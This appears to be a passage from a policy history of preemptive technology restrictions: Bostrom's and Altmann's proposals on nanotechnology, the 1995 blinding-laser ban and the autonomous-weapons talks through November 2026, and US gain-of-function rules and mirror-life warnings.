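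The Foresight Institute cited the recombinant DNA guidelines as proof that advance preparation works. But the National Institutes of Health could withhold grants from laboratories that broke its rules, and the institute had no comparable power. The institute's own guidelines could also make little difference in 2000 because no engineer was close to building a replicator, whereas biologists in 1975 were waiting for permission to resume experiments.

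### Bostrom's policies

Two years after Joy's essay, Bostrom tentatively ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, ahead of nuclear war. Like Drexler, he thought accidents were fairly easy to prevent. But he expected destructive replicators to be easier to build than defences against them, which would leave a period of vulnerability before the defences were ready. The policies he proposed were meant to get humanity through such periods.

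Bostrom wanted an international framework because everyone benefits when the risk of extinction falls, whether or not they contributed, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. National laws would also do little good if a less careful country went ahead. Others could offer such a country money to sign a treaty, but if its signature was essential, it could keep demanding more. Bostrom did not say how to design the framework and left specific policies to later work.

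Bostrom doubted that a ban on nanotechnology could be completely effective in a world with many independent states and limited surveillance. He therefore proposed differential technological development, a term his 2002 paper introduced. For nanotechnology, this meant having defences in place before many independent groups could build weapons. Drexler's selective delay had a similar purpose, but Bostrom made the order of inventions a general principle and applied it to other fields.

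Bostrom thought surveillance was worth developing quickly because it would make rules easier to enforce, though he wanted citizens to be able to monitor those doing the surveillance. He also favoured developing superintelligence early because it could help engineers build defences against replicators sooner, and he thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. This policy depends heavily on correctly predicting which technologies will protect people from others. Many researchers now consider superintelligence a greater danger than replicators.

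Protective work can also be difficult to separate from dangerous work. Bostrom described Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They then published the work. A policy to speed up pest control research would have sped up this discovery too.

Bostrom's direct programmes were much less speculative. Governments could fund more asteroid searches, appoint a watchdog to commission independent reviews of risky physics experiments, and prepare for epidemics by monitoring disease, stockpiling medicines and rehearsing quarantines. Preparing for epidemics would save lives even if no engineered plague ever came, so governments could see its value without accepting his forecasts.

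### When Bostrom would use force

Bostrom argued for attacking a country that refuses to restrict assemblers because he expected the technology to spread. After a leading laboratory built the first assembler, others would soon catch up, because nearly all the research was public. He predicted that hate groups, and eventually lone psychopaths, would obtain the technology and that one of them would destroy the biosphere. He suggested that the attackers might owe compensation to the country's people, many of whom would bear little blame for their leaders' decision.

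Bostrom argued that national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against an existential risk. He wanted people to discuss in advance the case for force, because democracies find it hard to act until they have seen a danger demonstrated, and a demonstration of an existential danger might kill everyone.

Bostrom's prediction that somebody would eventually release a replicator is plausible if enough people could make one. If 10,000 people had the means, and each independently had a 1-in-10,000 chance of using it in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year would be about 63%. But in his scenario, those refusing to sign are governments, and there would be far fewer of them. To justify attacking one, he has to assume that it would let the technology spread or release a replicator itself.

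He also has to assume that defence would be much harder than attack. Drexler saw no reason why assemblers should permanently favour the attacker, though he expected defenders to need time. Neither man could test his view, because the machines did not exist. A government in Bostrom's scenario could learn from a working assembler, but it would still have to compare attack and defence before the weapon had been tested or the defence finished.

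The weakest assumption is that force would work. Bostrom himself noted that nanotechnology needs neither radioactive materials nor large, easily identified plants, so the attackers might not know where to strike. Israel knew where Iraq's Osirak reactor was, but a country could hide assemblers in ordinary laboratories and, after an attack, use the published research to start again. Drexler had concluded that suppressing nanotechnology would require occupying the countries concerned, and Bostrom's scenario gives no good reason to think a smaller intervention would be enough.

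The target might also have nuclear weapons. Bostrom ranked nuclear war second on his list of sudden threats to human survival, so a government that attacked to prevent one such catastrophe could set off another. It would have to compare the two risks without being able to measure either.

Bostrom's claim that going ahead would amount to aggression is easier to accept if the country knows it is endangering everyone else. But the country might honestly disbelieve the forecast, or suspect that the coalition, which already had an assembler, wanted to keep a monopoly, much as the Soviet Union suspected the United States over the Baruch Plan. A public threat of attack could then encourage it to hide its work and hurry.

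If all of Bostrom's assumptions were true, his conclusion would be hard to reject, because holding back would mean accepting probable extinction. But a real government could easily believe them when they were false, and it could not undo an attack. Bostrom returned to the problem in 2019 with a broader theory, and strategists have since proposed sabotaging dangerous AI projects on partly similar grounds.

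### Preventive arms control

While these writers argued about extinction, armed forces were already paying for nanotechnology research. In *Military Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2004), the German physicist Jürgen Altmann reported that more than a quarter of spending under the US National Nanotechnology Initiative went to military work. Studies of the technology's effects had largely ignored military uses. He expected much smaller computers, miniature sensors, lighter weapons and autonomous systems of many sizes within 10 to 20 years.

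In preventive arms control, analysts work out what a new weapon could do and how armed forces would probably use it, then judge it against stated criteria. Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, asked whether each application would undermine arms-control treaties or the laws of war, whether it would start an arms race or spread easily to other countries, and whether it would endanger people, society or the environment. If the dangers are serious, analysts design both a limit that leaves room for civilian uses and a way to check that states comply.

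The results of the method varied by application. Limits on military computers would be impractical because civilian computers would be too similar. Sensors that detected germs could protect people and help inspectors check compliance with treaties. New chemical and biological weapons would threaten existing bans, and armed autonomous systems would threaten the laws of war. Altmann recommended banning the autonomous systems or, failing that, requiring a human to decide when to fire. He also recommended banning very small sensors and mobile robots, and a ten-year moratorium on non-medical alterations to soldiers' bodies. He developed these proposals into a book, *Military Nanotechnology* (Altmann, 2006).

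These limits were far more precise than the relinquishment Joy proposed. Most of them applied to a weapon whether or not its makers had used nanotechnology, so a manufacturer could not escape a ban on tiny robots by calling the technology something else. But such a ban would be hard to verify because the smallest robots would be the easiest to hide. Governments did not agree on a treaty on military nanotechnology, although campaigners later took up autonomous weapons.

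Altmann forecast much nearer technologies than Bostrom did, yet only about a third of the arrival dates in the 2006 book were roughly right, and the rest were five to ten years too early. Good criteria for assessing a technology do not correct errors in its forecast arrival date, so preventive arms control works best when analysts repeat the assessment as the technology develops.

### What became of the danger

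Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and a leading spokesman for the American nanotechnology programme, argued that assemblers could not work. He said that mechanical fingers would be too bulky to manipulate individual atoms in such a small space, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that machines could guide chemical reactions in other ways. The Foresight Nanotech Institute, which was hardly neutral, suggested that Smalley feared Joy's warnings would threaten government funding. Smalley's motives had no bearing on whether he was right about the chemistry.

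In 2004 Drexler himself weakened the case for the best-known danger, runaway replicators. He and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that engineers would not need free-living replicators to make things cheaply from molecules. The Foresight Institute explained that year that a replicator able to find its own fuel and carry all its own tools would be needlessly complicated and inefficient. Engineers could instead fix specialised machines in place inside a factory, where each would do one job and pass its product to the next. Such a factory could still make parts for more factories, so production could grow rapidly, but a machine removed from it would not work.

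This argument greatly weakened the fear of an accident, because nobody would build a free-living replicator by mistake while trying to build a useful factory. It did less to answer Bostrom's main worry, since a malicious person might want such a replicator because it could spread. But a malicious group would have to do the difficult engineering itself, because legitimate industry had no reason to build a free-living replicator. Molecular factories could also make ordinary weapons cheap and plentiful.

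Nobody has built a general assembler, so the guidelines have never had a real test, and the absence of gray goo is not evidence that they worked. The forecasts of 1986 and 2000 described a possible danger but were wrong about how engineers would probably try to make the technology useful. Joy was also wrong about the timing. His fears about genetics had a firmer basis, because living things already copy themselves and biologists already knew how to alter them.

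Acting on the nanotechnology forecasts was reasonable where it meant giving up little. In its guidelines, the Foresight Institute asked engineers to avoid a type of machine that they turned out not to need, and it could revise the rules as it learned more. Giving up nanotechnology as a whole would have been a much more damaging mistake. The word now covers products such as sunscreen ingredients and the tiny fatty particles that carry genetic material in some Covid-19 vaccines, none of which involves self-replicating machines.

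## The ban on blinding lasers and the campaign against autonomous weapons, 1995–2026

In 1995, governments banned blinding lasers, which manufacturers were almost ready to sell. These weapons fire a beam that destroys part of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Campaigners later used the ban as their model for stopping weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

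### How the laser ban came about

Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring the use of lasers against people illegal at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that a few states interested in such weapons objected, and that most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. She was a lawyer at the ICRC, which campaigned for the ban. Sweden made a similar proposal at the United Nations and met the same indifference.

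The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of regulation said that blinding a soldier was less cruel than killing him, and no crueller than many wounds from ordinary weapons. The experts therefore compared statistics on wounds and studied how people cope with different disabilities. They disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding soldiers with lasers, but most wanted a specific rule. They suggested adding it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon.

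The opportunity to ban blinding lasers came in 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly to strengthen its rules on landmines. Sweden pressed until the plans allowed for a new protocol as well. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban, and only the United States opposed having a protocol at all.

That spring Norinco, a Chinese company, advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. According to its leaflet, one of the device's main uses was to injure or "dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. An American company was about to make the US Army a laser that fitted on an M16 rifle. The army wanted it to find and jam optical equipment, but it could also blind people permanently from up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign because officials could no longer dismiss the weapon as a distant prospect. This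 fits Renic's view that the best time to make a rule is when a usable weapon looks imminent.

In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of several American laser programmes, which prompted the Pentagon to review its position. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in support of a ban. On 1 September Perry announced that the United States would prohibit the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations. The US Army received orders to end the rifle-mounted laser programme on 5 October, and the conference adopted the protocol eight days later.

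The United States gave up fairly little. Perry insisted on keeping the lasers that armies used to measure distances, guide weapons and destroy targets. The ICRC also expected a blinding laser to cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so the weapon was likely to spread. Experts at its 1991 meeting thought rich countries would have the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most.

### What the protocol forbids

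Protocol IV of the CCW prohibits states from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses, and from transferring such weapons to anyone. The delegates argued over the word "specifically", which France took to mean "exclusively". The ICRC persuaded them to state that the ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions.

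The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200. Someone with 20/200 vision has to be 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees from 200 feet. An eye specialist told the delegates that this scale measures blurring and is poorly suited to laser injuries, which destroy patches of the retina. The delegates kept the figure because they wanted some way to decide whether a state had broken the rule.

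States may still use lasers for other military purposes, even if the beam accidentally blinds someone, but they must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid this. They may also use lasers against optical equipment. Binoculars are a difficult case, because a laser does not damage them but can blind the person looking through them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could reasonably call that injury accidental, though the wording allows a government to disagree.

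Dazzling lasers, which briefly overwhelm a person's sight, are legal because the ban covers only weapons designed to blind permanently. American troops in Iraq later used them to warn drivers approaching checkpoints. A beam that only dazzles at a distance can injure someone at close range, so the duty to take precautions matters for these lasers too.

The protocol does not ban developing, producing or possessing blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The protocol has no inspectors. Even an Austrian proposal that parties consult one another about problems was dropped for lack of time.

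Doswald-Beck called the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle, though governments had also banned gas shells in 1899. The laser ban has lasted much better than that one. In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* stated that no country had produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict, and suggested that stigma may have helped. The claim about production is doubtful, since Norinco had been offering a blinding laser for sale. Low military value probably helped too, as it did with exploding bullets, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead.

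### From lasers to killer robots

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. A few days later the Pentagon issued a directive requiring that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without defining what level was appropriate. In April 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and later that year the members of the CCW agreed to discuss the subject.

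The laser ban was an obvious model for the campaign against autonomous weapons. It came from the same convention, the CCW, and showed that governments could outlaw a weapon without waiting for victims. In its 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, Human Rights Watch described fully autonomous weapons as "years, not decades, away" and drew several parallels with lasers.

The moral case against both blinding lasers and autonomous weapons drew on the Martens Clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague conference. Where no specific rule exists, the clause leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The European Parliament had used this language to condemn deliberate blinding, and Human Rights Watch applied it to machines that kill without compassion. Another parallel was that autonomous weapons were likely to spread. More than 3,000 AI and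 robotics researchers warned in a 2015 open letter that such weapons would need no rare materials and could become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

Human Rights Watch also used the laser ban to answer the fear that a prohibition would stifle useful technology. It argued that armies had kept their laser range-finders, and that a ban on autonomous weapons would likewise not affect self-driving cars or remotely piloted armed drones.

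But Human Rights Watch was asking for more than states had accepted in 1995, because it wanted to ban development as well as use. It acknowledged many differences between blinding lasers and killer robots, and argued that the revolutionary nature of killer robots made the case for a ban stronger. That may be true of the moral case, but it also makes a ban harder to achieve, because governments are much less willing to give up a revolutionary weapon than a marginal one.

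Human Rights Watch hoped that formal negotiations would begin after the CCW's review conference in December 2016 and produce a ban within one or two years. The conference instead set up a group of government experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The next review conference, in 2021, did not open treaty negotiations either.

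Outside the CCW, the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 in December 2023 for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons. The CCW's members had just asked their experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026), so the result could be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines. The Netherlands chaired the work and revised a draft from session to session. By September 2025, 42 countries thought the draft was good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

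### The dispute over a new treaty

Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law is enough. Armies must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. An army that released a machine that could not meet these requirements would already be breaking the law. In 1994, Sweden answered a similar argument about lasers by writing that general principles are not enough to settle whether a particular new weapon is legal. Existing law also does not specify how much a commander must know in advance about what an autonomous weapon will strike, where and when.

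Some people think such weapons could make war less cruel. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine does not panic or seek revenge, and can hold its fire in doubtful cases because it has no life to protect. Human Rights Watch replies that machines would also lack compassion and would never refuse an order to massacre civilians. In 2015 it doubted that they could reliably tell fighters from civilians when the two look alike. Tests could in principle compare how often machines and soldiers make mistakes. The result may change as the technology improves, so a case for prohibition that rests only on errors could weaken.

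The argument from dignity does not depend on error rates. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Many people share this view, but it is hard to say precisely why a death is worse when an algorithm decides it, since an artillery crew firing at a distant position does not consider each victim individually either. The argument has little force when the target is an incoming missile, which is one reason many proposals would treat weapons aimed at people more strictly.

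Accountability is a more practical problem. Hinds points out that nobody can hold a machine responsible for a war crime, so the commander must remain responsible. Governments that oppose a treaty can agree and say that the law already makes commanders responsible. But if a weapon does something its commander neither intended nor could have foreseen, a court might have no good grounds for convicting anyone.

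Autonomous weapons could also start or widen a war by accident. Jürgen Altmann, the physicist who had assessed military nanotechnology, and the political scientist Frank Sauer argued in 2017 that two opposing systems might react to each other faster than people could intervene. One side's software could mistake a harmless movement for an attack and fire, and the other side's would fire back. Arkin's argument does not cover this danger, because even accurate machines could respond too quickly to a false alarm.

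Verification is probably the hardest problem for a ban. The same drone can wait for a person to approve each strike or attack by itself, depending on its software, and an army can change the software after inspectors leave. Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013 that weapons keep tamper-proof records of the human decisions behind each attack. These records might help investigators after a suspicious strike if the weapon's owner cooperated, but they could not show that a country had no autonomous mode ready for a major war.

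The laser ban has worked without verification, but states had little to gain by breaking it. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better guide to what may happen when a government badly wants the forbidden weapon. An unverified treaty on autonomous weapons could still limit exports and set a standard for armies that care about their reputation, but it would be a poor guarantee against a determined rival.

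### Rosert and Sauer's criticism

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer supported regulating autonomous weapons but thought campaigners were using a poor strategy. In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), they compared the campaign with earlier ones against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. For each case, they examined how campaigners presented the issue, which people and organisations took part, and which institution was chosen for negotiations.

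They concluded that the campaign had copied strategies from past successes without adapting them to a very different problem. A landmine or a blinding laser is a particular kind of object, and campaigners could describe what it did to people in a sentence. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, from a small drone to a warship, and it may cover only some of the steps between finding a target and firing. A ban on "killer robots" therefore leads to long arguments about which machines count.

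Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to focus on the relationship between people and machines, and to ask for a positive duty to keep humans in control of the use of force. They thought the argument from dignity was sounder than the claim that autonomous weapons could never distinguish civilians from soldiers. They doubted that the CCW could produce a treaty, because it decides by consensus and so a single country can block one.

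Both of the earlier campaigns succeeded, so the comparison cannot show whether a better strategy would have failed against the same military interests. Russia or the United States could object to a duty of human control as easily as to a ban. The advice about definition is still convincing, and governments and campaigners have moved in that direction. In 2021 the ICRC recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and regulating the rest through human supervision and limits on targets, places and duration. Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, also wants both prohibitions and regulations.

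### Use on the battlefield

While the talks continued, armies came closer to using the weapons that campaigners wanted to ban. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which could be programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed a person on its own.

In Ukraine, jamming gave both sides a strong reason to make drones less dependent on their pilots. A pilot who steers by radio loses control when the enemy jams the signal, so engineers have built drones that can follow a target on their own for the last part of the flight. A person usually still picks the target. If the software can also choose a new target when it loses the original, the drone is an autonomous weapon by most definitions, although it may look the same.

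Reports from November 2026 describe limited use of autonomous weapons. NPR found that people still controlled, if very remotely, the semi-autonomous drones that were killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, activists said that drones able to strike independently had been deployed in a few instances but not widely. These accounts are difficult to reconcile exactly, because outsiders can rarely tell from a strike whether a person approved it. The UN blames drones for 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, which shows how deadly cheap drones have become but not whether they acted autonomously.

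### The 2026 negotiations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for opening treaty negotiations. In an appeal that August, the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

The government experts held their final session in Geneva at the start of September. On the last scheduled day, Le Poidevin reported that American and Russian objections might prevent any agreement (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). But on 5 September the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of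 trying to weaken the text. Human Rights Watch considered it weaker than the discussions had been, but a sufficient basis for a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

By then more than 70 states wanted to start negotiating. On 23 September ministers and UN officials met in New York and called for the CCW's review conference to open treaty talks in November. Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines sponsored the meeting along with the ICRC and other organisations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, was also a sponsor. Nigeria's defence minister, General Christopher Musa, said that rules would have to assure states that restraint would not harm their legitimate security interests.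 The September text did not provide that assurance, which any agreement between rivals needs.

In October seven countries formally proposed that experts spend 25 days in 2027 negotiating a new CCW protocol and deliver a draft that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The proposal did not list any particular prohibitions, but the negotiators were to build on the text agreed in September.

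When the review conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years discussing voluntary guidelines. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had reported that a large majority of the convention's members favoured binding rules, but every member had to accept the final text.

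Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty gave way during the last night. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed and broadly agrees with the news reports. The supporters first proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, then offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning they suggested a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both had been removed by half past three.

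On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". It goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, under which experts were to write only the elements of an instrument. But the members, who have discussed the subject since 2013, still have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding or voluntary, and any one of them can block it.

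The Future of Life Institute said the same day, in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), that campaigners must take the issue elsewhere. They have a precedent in landmines. When the CCW produced only weak rules on mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they agreed on a complete ban the following year. Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, or work through the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto.

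Such a treaty would probably lack Russia, the United States, India and Israel, which Lex International listed among the main opponents of negotiations. The landmine ban achieved a good deal without the largest military powers. Yet in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Countries that gave up autonomous weapons while a hostile neighbour kept them might also leave the treaty.

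### Whether a ban would still be preemptive

When Human Rights Watch asked for a preemptive ban in 2015, it could say that fully autonomous weapons did not exist. Only part of what campaigners now want would still be preemptive. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles and radars, so new rules on those would regulate existing practice. Weapons that seek out and attack people without human approval are at most in limited use, so a ban on them could still come before they spread.

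The comparison with 1995 is now much weaker even for those machines. Officials then were worried about a leaflet from an arms fair and a few prototypes, and no army depended on blinding lasers. Drones are now central to several wars, and every improvement in jamming makes human control harder to maintain. Their position is closer to that of airships in 1907, when Russia and other powers refused to renew the ban on aerial bombing because the technology had started to work. Autonomous weapons may also be easier to obtain than airships were. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some of them, and a treaty between governments would not bind those users directly.

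## Virus experiments and mirror life, 2011–2026

Biologists sometimes create something dangerous in experiments meant to protect people, whereas engineers design lasers and armed drones to harm an enemy. Since 2011 the US government has changed its policy several times on which of these experiments to fund. In 2024 a group of scientists asked for a halt at a much earlier stage, to work on mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet.

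### The ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. The teams wanted to learn whether H5N1 could start a pandemic, and which genetic changes officials tracking it in birds should watch for. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape, or that somebody would use the published methods to make it.

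In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to publish the results without the methods. In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day moratorium on such experiments, but they did not resume them until January 2013. In February 2013 the government issued new policies for research on H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins, as Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

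The attempt to keep the methods secret failed sooner. Officials had no workable way to share the methods only with scientists who needed them, and experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. Fouchier also explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. The advisory board then approved a revised version of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

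The board had stepped in only after the teams had made the viruses and many colleagues knew roughly how they had done it. Later American policy therefore focused on an earlier point, when a government agency decides whether to fund an experiment.

### The pause of 2014–2017

In 2014 American government laboratories had several safety lapses. Staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, a flu sample turned out to contain H5N1 bird flu, and someone found old vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House paused new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) halted 21 projects and later let 10 of them continue.

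Researchers' estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than three million. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such flu research in one high-containment laboratory had between a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier answered that an accident of that kind in his laboratory should happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had started from records of infections across many laboratories, while Fouchier relied on his own laboratory's extra precautions. Neither side could check its estimate against experience, because a pandemic from such an experiment would be rare by any of these estimates.

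The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review. A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services would examine a project before funding if it was likely to produce an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen". A pathogen qualified if it was highly transmissible, highly virulent and likely to spread uncontrollably among people. The pause had covered only three kinds of virus, while the review covered any pathogen that met this test. But the test was hard to meet, and the panel reviewed only a handful of projects.

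### How the definition grew

The Covid-19 pandemic made this narrow test much more controversial. Some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to wild or farmed animals. The United States had paid for experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, the city where the pandemic began, although the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that those viruses were only distantly related to the Covid-19 virus. In 2023 the biosecurity advisory board warned that reviewers who insisted on "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent germs could overlook experiments that might still cause a pandemic.

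The White House widened the rules in May 2024, though less than many scientists had feared. A germ that caused moderate disease could now fall under them if it was likely to spread uncontrollably. They also covered more research with possible military uses and put more emphasis on threats to crops and animals. In an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave the policy an "A minus" and called it clearer than the old guidance. He was disappointed, however, that the public would learn so little about the projects under review.

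On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to write a replacement policy. Several experts thought the order's wording was so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The deadlines for new rules passed without any being issued, as the magazine Reason (2025) reported that September.

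The replacement came on 20 July 2026. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that are meant to produce any of seven outcomes, or run a substantial risk of doing so, if they could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

- making a biological agent more harmful
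- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it to resist treatment or avoid detection
- making it hardier or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making a population more vulnerable to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

A researcher must certify in writing whether a proposal might fall under the ban. If it might, the researcher's institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a government-wide board advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers certified as outside the ban. A researcher whose experiment unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

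Most of the seven outcomes sometimes occur in ordinary infectious-disease research. For example, scientists adapt human viruses to infect mice so that they can test vaccines, and this changes which species the viruses infect. In practice, the boundary therefore depends on the second condition, which concerns consequences for society. The policy defines these consequences broadly enough to include lost trade. Reviewers are supposed to weigh them against possible medical benefits, and sensible reviewers could easily disagree about the same project.

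Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for years, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that banning such broad categories of research would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should instead pay for safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

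The projects that officials had already stopped support the critics' case. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, counts 40 that remained suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it differs greatly from the pandemic viruses that started the argument. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ASPR, the government's health preparedness office, replies that the policy combines several complex and subjective policies into a single clear standard and does not prohibit essential medical products. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and the suspension continues until they have done so and the review system is running.

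The earlier lists of germs and experiments were easy to apply but could miss a new danger. The 2026 definition covers new dangers, but scientists cannot tell in advance what it forbids. Delegates faced the same choice at The Hague in 1899, when Crozier wanted to ban cruel bullets in general and the majority preferred to ban bullets with a particular kind of jacket.

All these rules depend on federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety, and federal rules generally don't cover privately funded work unless it uses germs or toxins on a restricted list. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new law. The policy also lets scientists design dangerous organisms on a computer, as long as no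 country or institution of concern takes part. The NIH wants to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biological hazards and relax the rules for low-risk work.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth consistently uses one form of each, with "left-handed" amino acids in its proteins and "right-handed" sugars in its DNA. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, but nobody has made a living mirror cell. David Glickstein of the research organisation RAND writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) that scientists might be able to make one in the next ten to 30 years.

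In December 2024 Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Living things recognise and attack one another largely by the shapes of their molecules. An immune system detects bacteria when their parts fit its sensors, and cuts up their proteins to alert other cells. Mirror-image parts might not fit the sensors, and enzymes that cut ordinary proteins mostly cannot cut mirror ones. People, animals and plants might therefore have much weaker defences against mirror bacteria, and existing antibiotics might not work against them.

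The same mismatch could protect mirror bacteria outdoors. Viruses keep ordinary bacteria in check by taking over their internal machinery, which they could not do in a mirror cell. Microscopic predators might be unable to digest mirror cells. Mirror bacteria would have trouble finding food, since most nutrients would have the wrong handedness, but some nutrients have no handedness. With few viruses or predators to kill them, the bacteria might spread even on limited food, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and nobody could recall them once they had.

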